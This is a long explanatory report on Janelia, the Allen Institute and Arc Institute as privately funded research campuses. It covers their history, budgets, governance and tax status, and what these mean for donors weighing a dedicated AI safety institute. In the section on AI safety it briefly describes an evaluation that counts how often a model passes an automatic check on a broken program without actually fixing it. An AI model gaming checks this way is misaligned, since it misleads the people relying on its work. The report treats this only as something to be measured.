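# Janelia, the Allen Institute and Arc Institute as models of privately funded research campuses

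## The three campuses and why AI safety funders study them

Janelia Research Campus, the Allen Institute and Arc Institute are three American biology institutes that run mostly on private money. Each is a research campus, meaning a permanent institute that has its own building, staff and budget and does most of the research it funds on site. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large medical philanthropy, opened Janelia in Virginia in 2006. The Allen Institute started in Seattle in 2003 and Arc in Palo Alto, California, in 2021. Together they employ roughly 1,800 people, according to the latest counts. The tools they make for other biologists include brain maps, microscopes, fluorescent proteins and AI models of DNA.

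The founders of all three campuses thought universities were badly set up for some kinds of science, and they had enough money to try something else. Donors who want to make advanced AI safer are now considering a similar step, and these campuses are among the few large precedents.

### How a university lab runs

A university lab is run by one professor, the principal investigator (PI), who chooses its research and has to raise most of the money for it. In the United States, much of that money comes from government grants, each for a particular project lasting a few years. The PI writes a proposal and other scientists score it. If it wins, the grant pays for equipment and for the people who do the experiments.

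Most of those people are in training. PhD students stay for about five years, and postdocs, who have finished a PhD but do not yet have a lab, stay for a few years. When they leave, they often take the best working knowledge of the lab's methods with them. Few labs can offer a long career to a staff scientist, meaning a researcher or engineer who is past training and does not want to head a lab. The PI is working towards tenure, a permanent post that the department grants largely on the strength of published papers.

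### Janelia and the laboratories it copied

For decades, HHMI had funded biologists by putting them on its own payroll while they stayed at their universities. Janelia traces its origin to a 1999 conversation between HHMI's incoming president, the Nobel laureate Tom Cech, and the geneticist Gerald Rubin about what else the money could do. HHMI could have expanded its existing programme from 300 investigators to 360, according to *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, a 2019 account by Rubin, the campus's first director, and O'Shea, HHMI's president. In 2001 it chose to build a campus instead. It broke ground in 2003 on a site above the Potomac, 55 kilometres upstream from Washington, and opened the campus in 2006. Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* puts the construction cost at $500 million and the initial yearly budget at $80 million. HHMI could afford this because it had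 a $16 billion endowment, invested capital whose returns pay the yearly costs.

Rubin suspected that most science professors at universities no longer had time to do experiments, and an HHMI survey of its own investigators confirmed this. He thought that people can deal meaningfully with only about 20 others, so members of big labs talked mainly to each other. Janelia therefore capped its groups at six. He also thought that problems needing 15 or 20 years were too long for any government grant, and that tenure committees were bad at judging people who mainly worked collaboratively. Janelia therefore funds all its research internally, without government grants, and its PIs, whom it calls group leaders, do not have to teach and do not get tenure.

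HHMI's planners also believed that biologists kept running into technical barriers and that too few people were building the instruments to get past them. Much of Janelia's output is therefore tools for other scientists, including new microscopes, fluorescent dyes, strains of fruit fly with controllable genes, and GCaMP, a family of protein sensors that light up when a nerve cell is active. Some of these tools come from project teams, which are managed groups made up mostly of staff scientists. Each team builds one tool or dataset for many users.

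Rubin told Harvard Magazine, "Every idea we have here, I can tell you who we stole it from." Janelia's main sources were Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which developed the transistor and the laser, and the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. The Cambridge laboratory never had more than 250 scientists and support staff, yet its discoveries between 1950 and 1980 won Nobel Prizes on eight occasions, as Janelia's *Models of Inspiration* recounts. Both places had small groups, leaders who still did experiments, internal funding, excellent shared facilities and few permanent posts, and Janelia adopted all of these features.

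This argument is weaker than it looks because the planners picked two famous successes and listed what they had in common, which leaves out any laboratory that had the same practices and produced little. The list also includes full internal funding, which two other institutions the planners studied did not have. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island got about 80 percent of its funding from outside, and Carnegie's embryology department in Baltimore got half. Janelia presents both as scientific successes. Neither grants tenure, so the models do agree on that point. Full internal funding may still have been right for Janelia, but the precedents do not show that it is necessary.

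### The Allen Institute

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his sister Jody Allen founded the Allen Institute in 2003 with $100 million of his money. Its only job at first was to map where each of the mouse's more than 20,000 genes is switched on across the whole brain. The technique already existed, and labs routinely used it to look at one or two genes.

The founders were therefore working around a problem of scale. Neuroscience was done in individual labs, each "an island unto themselves", as the computational biologist Michael Hawrylycz, an early hire, put it in the Allen Institute's account of its beginnings. No single lab was going to cover 20,000 genes. The Human Genome Project had just shown that biologists could complete a huge project of this kind by organising for it, and most of Allen's first recruits came from genomics. Neuroscientists found them a little arrogant and doubted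 that they would finish or that the data would be any good.

The original plan was to split the work between two sites rather than build a campus. A university lab in Texas would run the experiments and a centre in California would analyse the data, with Allan Jones, later the chief executive, coordinating the two. The team dropped this plan early on and moved everything to Seattle, where the Allen Institute launched with four employees, three-year job contracts and one small rented laboratory. Jones has said he was not sure the institute would continue once the mouse brain map was done. About 65 people finished the map, the Allen Mouse Brain Atlas, on schedule in 2006. By then, Paul Allen had already asked them when they would map the human brain.

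More money followed. In 2012 Allen committed another $300 million over four years, which brought total support since the founding to $500 million, according to Xconomy's *Allan Jones, the Force Behind Paul Allen’s Vision for Brain Science*. Allen died in 2018. The institute's main supporter is now the Fund for Science and Technology, which his estate set up with $3.1 billion, as GeekWire's *Allen Institute's big new bet* reported in June 2026. The same article covers the launch of a $400 million effort to develop gene therapies for brain diseases, the first time the institute has made treatment a goal. Until then it had made maps, datasets and tools, and given them away. (The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a separate Seattle organisation that Paul Allen also founded.)

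### Arc Institute

Before founding Arc, Silvana Konermann, a biochemist at Stanford, Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley, and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, worked together on Fast Grants, a scheme that gave scientists money quickly during the Covid pandemic. Nearly 80 percent of its recipients said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. The Arc Institute launch statement uses this figure to argue that project grants keep scientists from their best ideas. The figure is decent evidence that grants influence what scientists study, but it doesn't show that the research they would do instead is better. The answers may also be biased, because the people asking had just given the recipients money.

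Arc's remedy is to fund individual scientists. Its principal investigators, called Core Investigators, get renewable eight-year terms that cover their salary, staff and projects. They may also hold posts at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco.

The founders' second complaint, similar to Janelia's, was that universities reward novelty, so scientists who want to spend their careers making methods reliable tend to leave for industry. Arc hires such people into Technology Centers, which are permanent teams of professional technical staff. In its launch statement, Arc also promised to help turn findings into companies, because the founders thought new treatments were stalling between the lab and the market.

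Arc launched with $650 million, according to Wikipedia's *Arc Institute*. The founding donors include Collison and his brother John, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and several people from the trading firm Jane Street. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Arc Research Institute* show about $286 million in contributions from 2021 to the end of 2024, which suggests that the donors are paying the $650 million over a long period rather than all at launch.

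Arc's best-known products so far are Evo 2, an AI model that can predict and design DNA sequences and was trained on genomes from all domains of life; bridge recombinases, a system for inserting, removing or flipping stretches of DNA; and State, a model that predicts how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes.

### The figures side by side

No single year has figures for all three campuses. Janelia's headcount and budget come from an undated Janelia flyer. The flyer describes the research area that began in 2019 but not the one that, according to Janelia's *About Us*, followed in 2022, so the figures date from between those years. The number of labs at Janelia comes from Rubin and O'Shea. The Allen Institute's headcount comes from *Allen Institute* in Cause IQ's directory of nonprofits, its spending from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Allen Institute*, and its list of divisions from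 its own *Allen Impact 2025*. Arc's spending also comes from its tax filings, and its other numbers come from its website as of November 2026.

| | Janelia | Allen Institute | Arc Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | Decision in 2001, opening in 2006 | 2003 | 2021 |
| Source of money | HHMI's endowment | Paul Allen; now mainly the fund his estate set up | A group of donors, many from technology and finance |
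| Latest headcount | About 600 (between 2019 and 2022) | 791 (2022) | More than 400 (November 2026) |
| Latest yearly budget | $130 million (between 2019 and 2022) | $270.7 million spent (2024) | $82.8 million spent (2024) |
| Number of labs | 41 (2019) | No comparable count; seven research divisions (2026) | 14, plus five Technology Centers (November 2026) |
| Main products | Microscopes, dyes, GCaMP sensors, fly strains, a wiring diagram of the fly brain | Gene and cell-type atlases of the brain, a wiring diagram of part of the mouse brain, stem cell lines, immune-system data | Evo 2, bridge recombinases, State |

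The figures in the budget row cover different things. Janelia's covers the campus alone, since HHMI pays for its university investigators separately. Arc's includes grants to professors who stay at their universities, and the Allen Institute's probably does too, because its Frontiers Group supports scientists around the world. Dividing any of these budgets by the headcount beneath it would give a poor estimate of the cost per researcher.

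The gap in the labs row reflects a real difference between the institutes. The Allen Institute organises its work in large divisions, which it has called accelerators since 2026, so readers would learn little about it from a count of PIs.

Arc has also grown quickly, which the table doesn't show. Cause IQ's *Arc Research Institute* lists 51 employees for 2022. Arc spent $32.8 million that year, and its spending rose about two and a half times over the next two years. In its launch statement, Arc had promised gradual growth through 2025. The Allen Institute took 15 years to grow from four people to nearly 500.

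### The AI safety case

The AI safety work that might call for a campus like these falls mainly into two fields. The first, interpretability, explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and calculates with them, following rules that emerged in training and that no programmer wrote. Suppose a researcher notices that one pattern in those numbers appears whenever the model does addition. If she suppresses the pattern and the model starts getting sums wrong while its other writing stays normal, she has learned something about how it adds that she could not have learned by reading its answers.

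Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. An evaluator might give a model a hundred broken programs to repair, each with an automatic check that is easy to pass without fixing the program, and count how often the model does that.

Some of what the founders disliked about university labs would plausibly hurt AI safety research too. A test of this kind becomes outdated as models improve, and somebody has to keep rebuilding it, which is poor material for a PhD thesis. Interpretability researchers depend on shared software much as biologists depend on microscopes, and university labs may struggle to hire good engineers to build it because those engineers have other job offers.

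The question has become pressing because people with shares in frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have become new donors. They could fund a large institute, university labs or many small nonprofits. An institute is the hardest of these to reverse. HHMI, for example, had put half a billion dollars into a building before Janelia had produced anything.

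Private research campuses and AI safety funding already overlap. Tuna, one of Arc's founding donors, chairs Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research. In February 2026 Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and HHMI (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*), but these concern the use of AI in biology and don't bear directly on safety.

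A donor who wants to copy one of the three campuses needs to consider how differently they began. Paul Allen had a task and a deadline, and the Allen Institute grew around them. HHMI had firm views on how scientists should work, and started building Janelia before deciding what they would work on. Arc's founders had a theory about funding and a broad interest in complex disease. A donor who has just made a fortune from AI shares and is worried about where the technology is going does not yet have a specific task, a view of how scientists should work, or a theory about funding.

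## Choosing a problem that needs its own institute

Of the three campuses, only the Allen Institute started with a research problem. Janelia picked its fields later, and Arc has added two institute-wide problems to the questions its scientists choose themselves.

### How each campus found its problem

The mouse brain atlas that Paul Allen chose had a clear endpoint, which was a great practical advantage. The neuroscientist Ed Lein, who joined in 2004, told the Allen Institute that his previous research had been like a tiny piece of the same puzzle. So university labs were already producing fragments of the map, and funding more labs would probably have produced more fragments, which might not have fitted together because each lab would have prepared and photographed its tissue in its own way.

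The drawback is that the staff have no work left once the product is finished. Paul Wohnoutka, who came in 2003 to automate the laboratory, expected the staff to grow to about 30 and finish in three years. Instead the team went on to the developing mouse brain, the mouse spinal cord and the human brain. The gene therapy effort that Lein leads, which GeekWire reported in 2026, is more open-ended. It covers Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, Huntington's, ALS and Lewy body dementia, and nobody can say in advance how many people or years it needs. Drug companies and university labs also work on these diseases, so the institute has to justify the effort by what it already knows about brain cells, not by a lack of other research.

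HHMI planned Janelia's culture and began construction before it held workshops to choose the research fields. In 2004 it chose two: how circuits of nerve cells store and process information, and new imaging methods with the software to analyse the images. According to Rubin and O'Shea, HHMI judged that both had too little support for their potential and would suit Janelia's unusual set-up.

Putting the culture first meant that Janelia could outlive any one field, but also that HHMI designed the labs before it knew what they would have to do. The small labs were good at inventing sensors and microscopes but often couldn't scale them up into tools that hundreds of other labs could rely on, so Janelia had to add project teams.

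Arc began with people rather than a specific problem. *The Arc Model* promises Core Investigators "complete autonomy" and names only a broad starting field, complex diseases such as neurodegeneration, cancer and immune dysfunction. It assigns the Technology Centers work that has become too complicated for any single lab, such as building models of human tissue or editing genomes. Arc Institute now describes these centres as hubs for two institute-wide initiatives.

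The Virtual Cell Initiative is trying to build an AI model that predicts how different types of cell respond to drugs and genetic changes. To train it, Arc is measuring billions of cells after altering them chemically or genetically. If the model becomes accurate enough, researchers could use it to find changes that would return a diseased cell to a healthy state. The Alzheimer's Disease Initiative uses lab-grown models of human brain tissue that contain several types of cell. Its researchers systematically disturb these models to find out which genes, pathways and environmental factors drive the disease, and then aim to develop drugs against those causes. Arc says it took on both problems because they need data on an unprecedented scale, long-term focus and many disciplines at once. That seems similar to the reasoning behind the mouse atlas, but neither problem has as clear an endpoint as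 the atlas did, because a predictive model, for example, can always be made more accurate.

### Sixty more investigators or a campus

In 2001, HHMI chose between building Janelia and increasing the number of its investigators from 300 to 360. The second option was strong because HHMI investigators already had generous money and wide freedom while they stayed at their universities, so 60 more of them would have avoided many of the faults of government grants. A campus is therefore harder to justify against this option than against government grants. If the only problem is that grants are short and cautious, a donor can make longer and bolder ones without paying for a building.

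A founder can turn HHMI's choice into a test by imagining that the money a campus would cost went instead to the best available people where they already work, for as long as the campus would have supported them. If they would do the work to the same standard in about the same time, the problem doesn't need a campus. Rubin and O'Shea ask much the same question about Janelia's past work and call it the "deletion test".

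Some of Arc's activities need a dedicated institute more than others. Its Innovation Investigators get five years of unrestricted money while staying at their universities, so scientists can have that freedom without moving. Core Investigators get longer terms and better facilities, but they could probably do much of their work at Stanford with the same funding. Measuring billions of cells by consistent methods is much harder to divide among independent labs.

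The test doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving. Rubin and O'Shea explain that important areas are often neglected because they don't fit the agendas of funding agencies, carry too much risk, or need patient work across disciplines. In all of these explanations, the neglected area is worth studying. But scientists may also have neglected a problem because they judged it a bad one, and a founder who looks for work that nobody else will do is going to find many such problems.

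HHMI also had an easier decision than most donors because it already funded 300 investigators. The alternative to Janelia was to fund another 60, who would presumably have been a little less outstanding, and HHMI could keep funding the original 300 while it experimented. Even in 2019, Janelia took just under 15 percent of HHMI's yearly operating budget. A donor who has not yet funded the obvious people in AI safety has to compare a campus with funding the first 60 of them, which makes the campus much harder to justify.

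### Janelia's 15-year plan

By the late 2010s Janelia was a leader in both its original fields. Staying in them would have been easy, but Rubin and O'Shea thought it would not justify HHMI's continued investment. If Janelia succeeded in opening up a field, other funders would move in and universities could carry on the work, and if it failed for long enough, it should leave. They also thought nobody could recognise the right moment to leave as it happened, so they wanted to set the date in advance. After watching the first two fields for 12 years, they settled on a limit of 15. A deadline would also create some urgency and counteract a slow drift towards conventional academic habits.

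The 2019 plan had three research areas, with start dates five years apart. Each would last 15 years, so once all three were running, one would end and another begin every five years. Adding the third area would increase the number of group leaders from about 45 to 60. HHMI would choose new areas through open competitions, the first in 2019/20 and the next in 2024/25. Janelia treats tool-building and theory as permanent core areas that adapt as needs change, because a good microscope is useful in any research area.

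In 2019, Janelia formed the first area under the new system, Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, without a competition. It regrouped its existing neurobiology labs around the question of how the brain enables cognition.

For the second area, HHMI's *Research Head/Senior Group Leader, Janelia Research Campus* invited scientists anywhere in the world to propose a field and lead it at Janelia. The winner would get about $250 million over 15 years for a team of up to 15 group leaders. Applicants had until June 2019 to submit a two-page proposal. An advisory board of scientists from universities, other institutions and industry would help HHMI pick semi-finalists, who could then hold workshops at Janelia to refine their ideas and look for collaborators. The semi-finalists would submit 12-page proposals in January 2020 and present them at a symposium on 17 to 19 March. HHMI's leaders would choose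 the winner by that summer.

Janelia (2020) announced in October that its next research area would be 4D Cellular Physiology, the study of how cells are built and how they interact inside living tissue. Three of Janelia's own scientists would lead the planning: Ron Vale, its executive director, Nelson Spruston and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz. The announcement did not mention a competition or a winner. A winner would also have arrived with a detailed plan, but Janelia spent the following year holding workshops to identify the important questions. Covid may have disrupted the competition, since the symposium was due to start four days after the US government declared a national emergency. Whether or not the competition was completed, Janelia chose insiders to lead the new area. Janelia (2022) made Lippincott-Schwartz the area's permanent head and set the launch for that September.

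In an interview with the American Society for Cell Biology, Lippincott-Schwartz argued that Janelia suited the field because it already had the right tools, including electron microscopes that could image whole cells and tissue in fine detail. That is a good reason to expect the work to go well at Janelia, but a weaker reason to think it would not happen elsewhere, which is HHMI's test.

The 2024/25 competition does not seem to have taken place, since Janelia lists only the two areas. In June 2026, Janelia abandoned the rest of the plan. *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reported that it would close both areas, one after about seven years and the other after less than four. Rubin said that both had "first-rate" investigators but did not meet the standard that "if they weren't doing it at Janelia, it wouldn't happen."

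Their replacement is a tiny fish called Danionella. Adults have see-through skin and lack the top part of the skull, so a microscope could in principle record all of their roughly 650,000 nerve cells while the animal behaves. Janelia is also developing an AI system to suggest hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the data. Janelia expects the number of scientists working on the fish to rise from about 10 to 100 or more, according to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* O'Shea told NPR she would be "ecstatic" if they understood one complex behaviour, such as schooling, in 10 years.

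Rubin may well be right that mouse neuroscience no longer needs Janelia, since many university labs do it. But Nick Steinmetz, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told McMurray that the fish was a "niche topic of uncertain value". That few others study it doesn't show that it is valuable. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2019. Rubin and O'Shea had wanted fixed terms because they doubted that anyone could tell in real time when a field had stopped needing Janelia, yet seven years later Janelia's leaders decided that they could. The old plan had room for a third area at about this time, so Janelia could have added Danionella without closing the other two, though at greater cost.

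Six to eight rodent labs have to wind down within about three years, and Janelia plans to give each investigator an extra $1 million for the move. It offered other labs the chance to switch to the new projects. One departing group leader said that four or five years had been enough to set up experiments but not to turn them into papers. People in that position had taken on slow problems partly because Janelia had promised to support the field for 15 years. Janelia's *Our Model* quotes HHMI's motto, "People Not Projects", but these investigators are leaving because of what their labs study.

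### Four tasks for an AI institute

HHMI's test gives different answers for four things that a new AI safety institute might do.

A catalogue of model internals is the closest to an atlas. Researchers would take one openly available model and list the patterns in its internal numbers, recording what sets off each pattern and how the output changes when they suppress it. They can already do this for single patterns, much as labs could already look at one or two genes. A catalogue needs one team, or at least one procedure, because sixty independent investigators would each pick the patterns and models that interested them, and their results would be hard to combine.

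The catalogue may not need a permanent campus, however. Allen's staff first planned to split the mouse atlas between Texas and California, and a model's internal numbers are much easier to send between sites than brain tissue. The catalogue's entries would also be harder to define, because interpretability researchers still disagree about what the basic units inside a model are, whereas Allen's team knew that each entry would be a gene. And unlike a mouse brain, a model could be obsolete before a three-year project had finished describing it. I would want a pilot on a small model before anyone leased a building.

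A shared toolkit for looking inside models, with software to record and alter a model's internal numbers without writing new code for every model, would be a tool in Janelia's sense. A small lab could build the first version on a grant. It would be harder to keep fixing bugs, writing instructions and adapting the software to each new type of model, and Janelia found that it needed project teams for this stage. Rubin and O'Shea say that putting tool-builders next to tool-users made development much faster. That probably matters less for software, because users can download it and report problems from anywhere. A permanent team of engineers with long-term funding would be enough, and an institute founded for another purpose could house them.

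A standing evaluation service would run the same tests on every important new model, publish comparable results and replace tests that were no longer useful. Although each test is a tool, most of the service's work would be maintenance. Sixty well-funded professors would invent many clever tests, but few of them would want to rerun the same tests the following year. Of the four tasks, this one has the strongest case for a permanent organisation, because the work has no natural end and would stop being useful soon after the staff left. The three campuses offer less guidance here than on the other tasks, since none of their founders set out to provide a testing service. The service would need permanent staff, but whether it also needs its own building depends largely on how securely it has to handle the models.

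Open-ended theory suits a small lab and doesn't need its own institute. A theorist might ask what it means for a model to have a goal, or when good behaviour in tests is evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. She needs time, a few colleagues and freedom to change direction, all of which a long grant can provide at a university. Janelia has theorists on campus largely because they help experimenters decide what to measure and interpret the results. That is a reason to include some theorists in an institute that already has experiments to run, but not to build an institute for theory.

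The founder is choosing between funding a task and funding a group of people. If she mainly wants to back good theorists, or a toolkit that a dozen engineers could maintain, she should make long grants and skip the campus. If she wants a catalogue, she can hire a team for three years, as Allen did, and decide whether to make it permanent when she sees the result. An evaluation service needs an open-ended commitment from the start. In every case, she should tell recruits how long she will support the work and what could make her stop early, because the people best suited to slow problems lose most if she changes her mind.

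## Setting up the legal form, the board and the director's powers

A founder who promises scientists 15 years of support must also decide who can end that support early. At Janelia, its parent, HHMI, has that power. The Allen Institute and Arc are separate nonprofits with their own boards, but funders have more influence at both than the list of directors suggests.

### Who is in charge

Janelia is a division of HHMI, and its director is one of HHMI's vice presidents, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*. HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, and its trustees rank above the director. The trustees meet four times a year and serve five-year terms, according to HHMI. They oversee net assets of $27.6 billion, and Janelia is a small part of HHMI's spending, so they probably don't examine it closely. The president and the director seem to make the big decisions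 together. O'Shea and Rubin, for example, presented the 2019 plan jointly. Group leaders choose their own experiments, but HHMI can end Janelia's work in their field.

In August 2026 the Allen Institute had a board of 13, chaired by Jody Allen. According to the institute, the other members include Marcia McNutt of the National Academy of Sciences, Aviv Regev of the drug company Genentech, and Janelia's Gerald Rubin. The board oversees the president, Rui Costa, who is not a member. Under Costa, an executive vice president runs each large research division, so a scientist who wants to work on something else must persuade at least two levels of management.

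Jody Allen also chairs the institute's main supporter, the Fund for Science and Technology, according to the Allen Institute's *Jody Allen*. Contributions made up 97 percent of the institute's revenue in 2024. The other directors could in principle outvote her, but she would still chair the fund that pays for most of what they approve. Her brother's position was even less formal. The institute depended on Paul Allen's money, but he isn't among the directors ProPublica lists for 2015 to 2018.

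Patrick Collison, Arc's co-founder and donor, seems to be in a similar position, since Arc's tax filings don't list him among its directors and officers. The 2024 filing in ProPublica lists three directors, Nathaniel Friedman, Reid Hoffman and Susan Li, and Arc paid each of them $36,000. The filings for 2021 to 2023 list only Friedman with that title. Silvana Konermann, the executive director, also runs a lab at Arc.

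Arc promises its Core Investigators autonomy, so neither Konermann nor the board can redirect their research mid-term without breaking that promise. Management has much more control over the Technology Centers.

Some entries in this table follow from how the institutes are organised and not from a published rule.

| Decision | Janelia | Allen Institute | Arc Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the director | HHMI's president and trustees | The board | The board |
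| Setting the budget | HHMI's president and trustees | The board, within what its main funder gives | The board, within what donors give |
| Closing a programme | HHMI's president and Janelia's director | The president and the board | The executive director and the board |
| Overruling a scientist on what to study | HHMI can close a field, but group leaders choose their experiments | Division heads and the president | Managers, in the Technology Centers; nobody, for a Core Investigator in mid-term |

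Boards also oversee finances, so a founder who fills one with biologists or AI researchers still needs a member who reads the accounts. In its 2024 tax filing, the Allen Institute reported a "significant diversion of assets", the form's term for unauthorised use of money or property above a threshold, which is $250,000 for an institute of that size.

### Changes of director

Rubin led Janelia until January 2020, Ron Vale from February 2020 to July 2024, and Nelson Spruston from August 2024. Both former directors went back to running labs on the campus. HHMI has also changed presidents twice during Janelia's existence, from Tom Cech to Robert Tjian and then to O'Shea. Each of these changes in president was a risk for Janelia, because the new president could have preferred to spend the money on university investigators.

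Allan Jones, one of the Allen Institute's four founding employees, became its first chief executive in 2010. GeekWire reported that when he decided to step down, he agreed to stay until his successor arrived and then join the board as president emeritus. Costa replaced him in 2022. Jones was still a director in 2024 but had left the board by August 2026.

Keeping a former director involved preserves knowledge that would be hard to replace. It can also make a change of course awkward, particularly at the Allen Institute, where Jones joined the board that supervised his successor. The awkwardness isn't inevitable, since Rubin publicly defended Janelia's decision to abandon the 15-year plan he had helped to write.

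Arc has not yet had to replace Konermann as executive director, so it is unknown how well it would work under someone who didn't found it. Its chief operating officer, Kaitlin Browman, left in February 2022, and Alden Woodrow had taken over by the end of that year. That job is unusually important at Arc because Konermann also runs a lab.

### Outside advice

All three institutes could get outside scientists to tell them that a programme is going badly, but it matters more whether anyone has to act on that advice. HHMI's trustees have had a research committee, which the geneticist Joseph Goldstein chaired in 2019. The advisory board that HHMI planned for its 2019 competition could not have chosen the winner. The Allen Institute has advisers separate from its board, and it also has scientists on the board, who can vote. Arc Institute's *Meet Our Leadership Teams* introduces the founders and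 mentions no advisory board.

Advisers are a weak check on the person who appoints them. In an extreme example from HHMI's history, Howard Hughes's personal physician headed its Medical Advisory Board in the 1950s, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*. A director will tend to choose advisers who like the institute's approach, and will be the first to read their report. An outside review is more useful when the board picks the reviewers and hears from them directly.

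### The legal forms

US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation typically gets its money from one rich donor or family, and the law regulates it more strictly. It pays a 1.39 percent tax on its net investment income, according to the IRS. A charity counts as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. A research institute can qualify mainly by getting its money from enough people or by doing medical research.

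*Sec. 1.170A-9 Definition of section 170(b)(1)(A) organization*, on Tax Notes, gives the Treasury's rules for both. To qualify through public support, an institute normally has to get at least a third of its support from government or the general public, measured over five years. Each private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 percent of the institute's total support. If twelve donors paid for everything, at most 24 percent would count as public support, and the institute would fail the one-third test.

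An institute with at least 10 percent public support can still qualify, but it has to keep seeking new public or government money and satisfy the IRS on other points, including whether its board represents the public or a small number of donors. A founder who takes this route may therefore have to give up some control of the board. New charities get five years to build up their public support if they can reasonably expect to succeed.

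A medical research organisation is a public charity even if one person pays for all of it. This is a big advantage for a donor like Paul Allen, but the conditions are specific:

- The institute's main purpose must be research into the causes, diagnosis, treatment, prevention or control of human disease or impairment. Basic biology, chemistry and psychology can count.
- It must do the research itself, continuously, and together with a hospital. It needs no formal affiliation, but the two must have an understanding that they will keep cooperating closely. Working next door to the hospital and using its facilities would normally be enough, and so would an arrangement to share staff and facilities whenever this would help the research.
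- It must either devote more than half of its assets to the research or spend at least 3.5 percent of its endowment on it each year. It can also meet either test on a four-year average. Grants to other organisations don't count.

An institute can fail the spending rule even if it spends all its income on research. In one of the Treasury's examples, an organisation owns $100 million of shares in a single company, receives $3.3 million in dividends and spends all of it on medical research. It fails because it has spent only 3.3 percent of the value of its shares. A new institute gets up to three years to start operating, and has to show the IRS detailed plans for its research, staff and buildings.

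A private operating foundation is a private foundation that mainly runs its own programmes instead of giving grants. It must spend at least 85 percent of its adjusted net income, or of a minimum investment return set by law, whichever is lower, directly on its own charitable work. It must also pass one of three further tests, according to the IRS. One of these requires it to use at least 65 percent of its assets for that work, according to the law firm Hurwit & Associates. Other foundations can count grants to an operating foundation towards the amount they must give away each year. With narrow exceptions, they can't count grants to an ordinary private foundation, so an institute that hopes for their support should avoid becoming one.

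### Which forms the campuses use

HHMI is a medical research organisation. According to its *2011 Annual Report* (2011), the law requires it to spend at least 3.5 percent of its endowment on research each year, excluding grants and the cost of managing investments. On the $16.1 billion endowment HHMI had then, the minimum was about $560 million a year. The rule may help explain why HHMI puts university scientists on its own payroll, since paying an employee to do research counts towards the minimum and giving a professor a grant does not. Janelia's spending also counts. HHMI's link with hospitals presumably comes from its investigators at university medical centres, because Janelia is on a rural site by the Potomac.

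HHMI's tax status took decades to settle. In 1955 the IRS called HHMI "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income", but it accepted it as a charity in 1957. Thirty years later the details were still in dispute. HHMI's then president, Donald Fredrickson, complained in The Scientist's *Donald Fredrickson* that the institute needed a clearer definition of what a medical research organisation could do. A settlement then required HHMI to spend $50 million a year on top of its existing $200 million, according to The Scientist's *HHMI to Boost, Broaden Spending on Research*, and allowed it to fund education for the first time.

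The Allen Institute and Arc appear to use the same form. The BRAIN Initiative, an American neuroscience programme, describes the Allen Institute as a medical research organisation, and 501c3lookup, a directory of nonprofits, lists Arc in the tax category for hospitals and medical research organisations. Both file the tax return for public charities, although nearly all their money comes from donations, many of them very large. Arc's hospital link could come through Stanford or the University of California, San Francisco, both of which have hospitals.

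### What is left for an AI institute

An institute that studies language models can't use this form, because medical research would have to be its main purpose. Interpretability research doesn't count as medical research just because it borrows from neuroscience, and running a medical project, such as a study of whether chatbots make psychosis worse, wouldn't be enough.

Ai2, the AI institute that Paul Allen founded separately, is a useful precedent. Charity Navigator lists it as a publicly supported charity, and it filed the public charity's return for 2021 and 2022. ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* shows that it filed the private foundation's return for 2023 and 2024. It probably switched because its five years as a new charity ran out before it had found enough public support. Its spending still grew from $97 million in 2022 to $145 million in 2024, and its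 board of seven included only one member of the Allen family.

The tax on investment income is a minor cost for an institute that spends money as it arrives. Ai2 earned about $670,000 in interest in 2024, and the tax on that at 1.39 percent would be roughly $9,000. Even an endowed institute with $50 million of net investment income would owe about $700,000. The restrictions matter more, especially those on business dealings between a foundation and its main donors.

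The founder could also set up the institute inside an existing public charity or university, much as HHMI did with Janelia, instead of creating a new organisation. This would save time, but the host's board would make the final decisions, and a later president of the host might be less enthusiastic about the institute than the founder.

### A strong founder or an independent board

Rubin and O'Shea argue that an unusual research culture needs management to protect it. They found that without an "opposing force provided by management", Janelia drifted towards preserving successful programmes and documenting individual achievement. They were Janelia's managers, so they are not neutral, but the claim is plausible. A committee of successful professors might, with a good reason each time, gradually relax rules such as keeping labs small and not offering tenure.

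HHMI's early years are the best argument against giving a founder sole control. Howard Hughes was its only trustee and gave it his shares in Hughes Aircraft, a large defence contractor, according to Wikipedia's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*. He had as much freedom to protect an unconventional institute as any founder could have, but people generally regarded HHMI as a tax haven. It became a major funder of science only after Hughes had died and new trustees had sold the aircraft company for about $5 billion. If a founder is wrong about an institute's purpose and nobody can outvote him, the mistake may continue for as long as he is in charge.

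The Allen Institute broadened its board after its founder died. In 2019, according to the institute, three outsiders joined the seven existing directors: executives from JPMorgan Chase and Deloitte, and a former governor of Washington State. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, followed in 2021. Since then the institute has taken on the more familiar goal of treating disease. A more conventional board may have influenced that change, but it could just as easily have come from the chair, who has held her post throughout and also chairs the institute's main funder.

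Janelia's closures in 2026 show why it is hard to choose between an independent board and a strong parent. HHMI's control of Janelia made it easy both to promise 15 years of support and to change direction after less than four. An independent board might have asked why HHMI was ending the commitment early and made HHMI honor it. But it might also have kept the mouse labs open indefinitely because they were productive and its members admired them, and Janelia would then have become the ordinary neuroscience institute that Rubin and O'Shea were trying to avoid.

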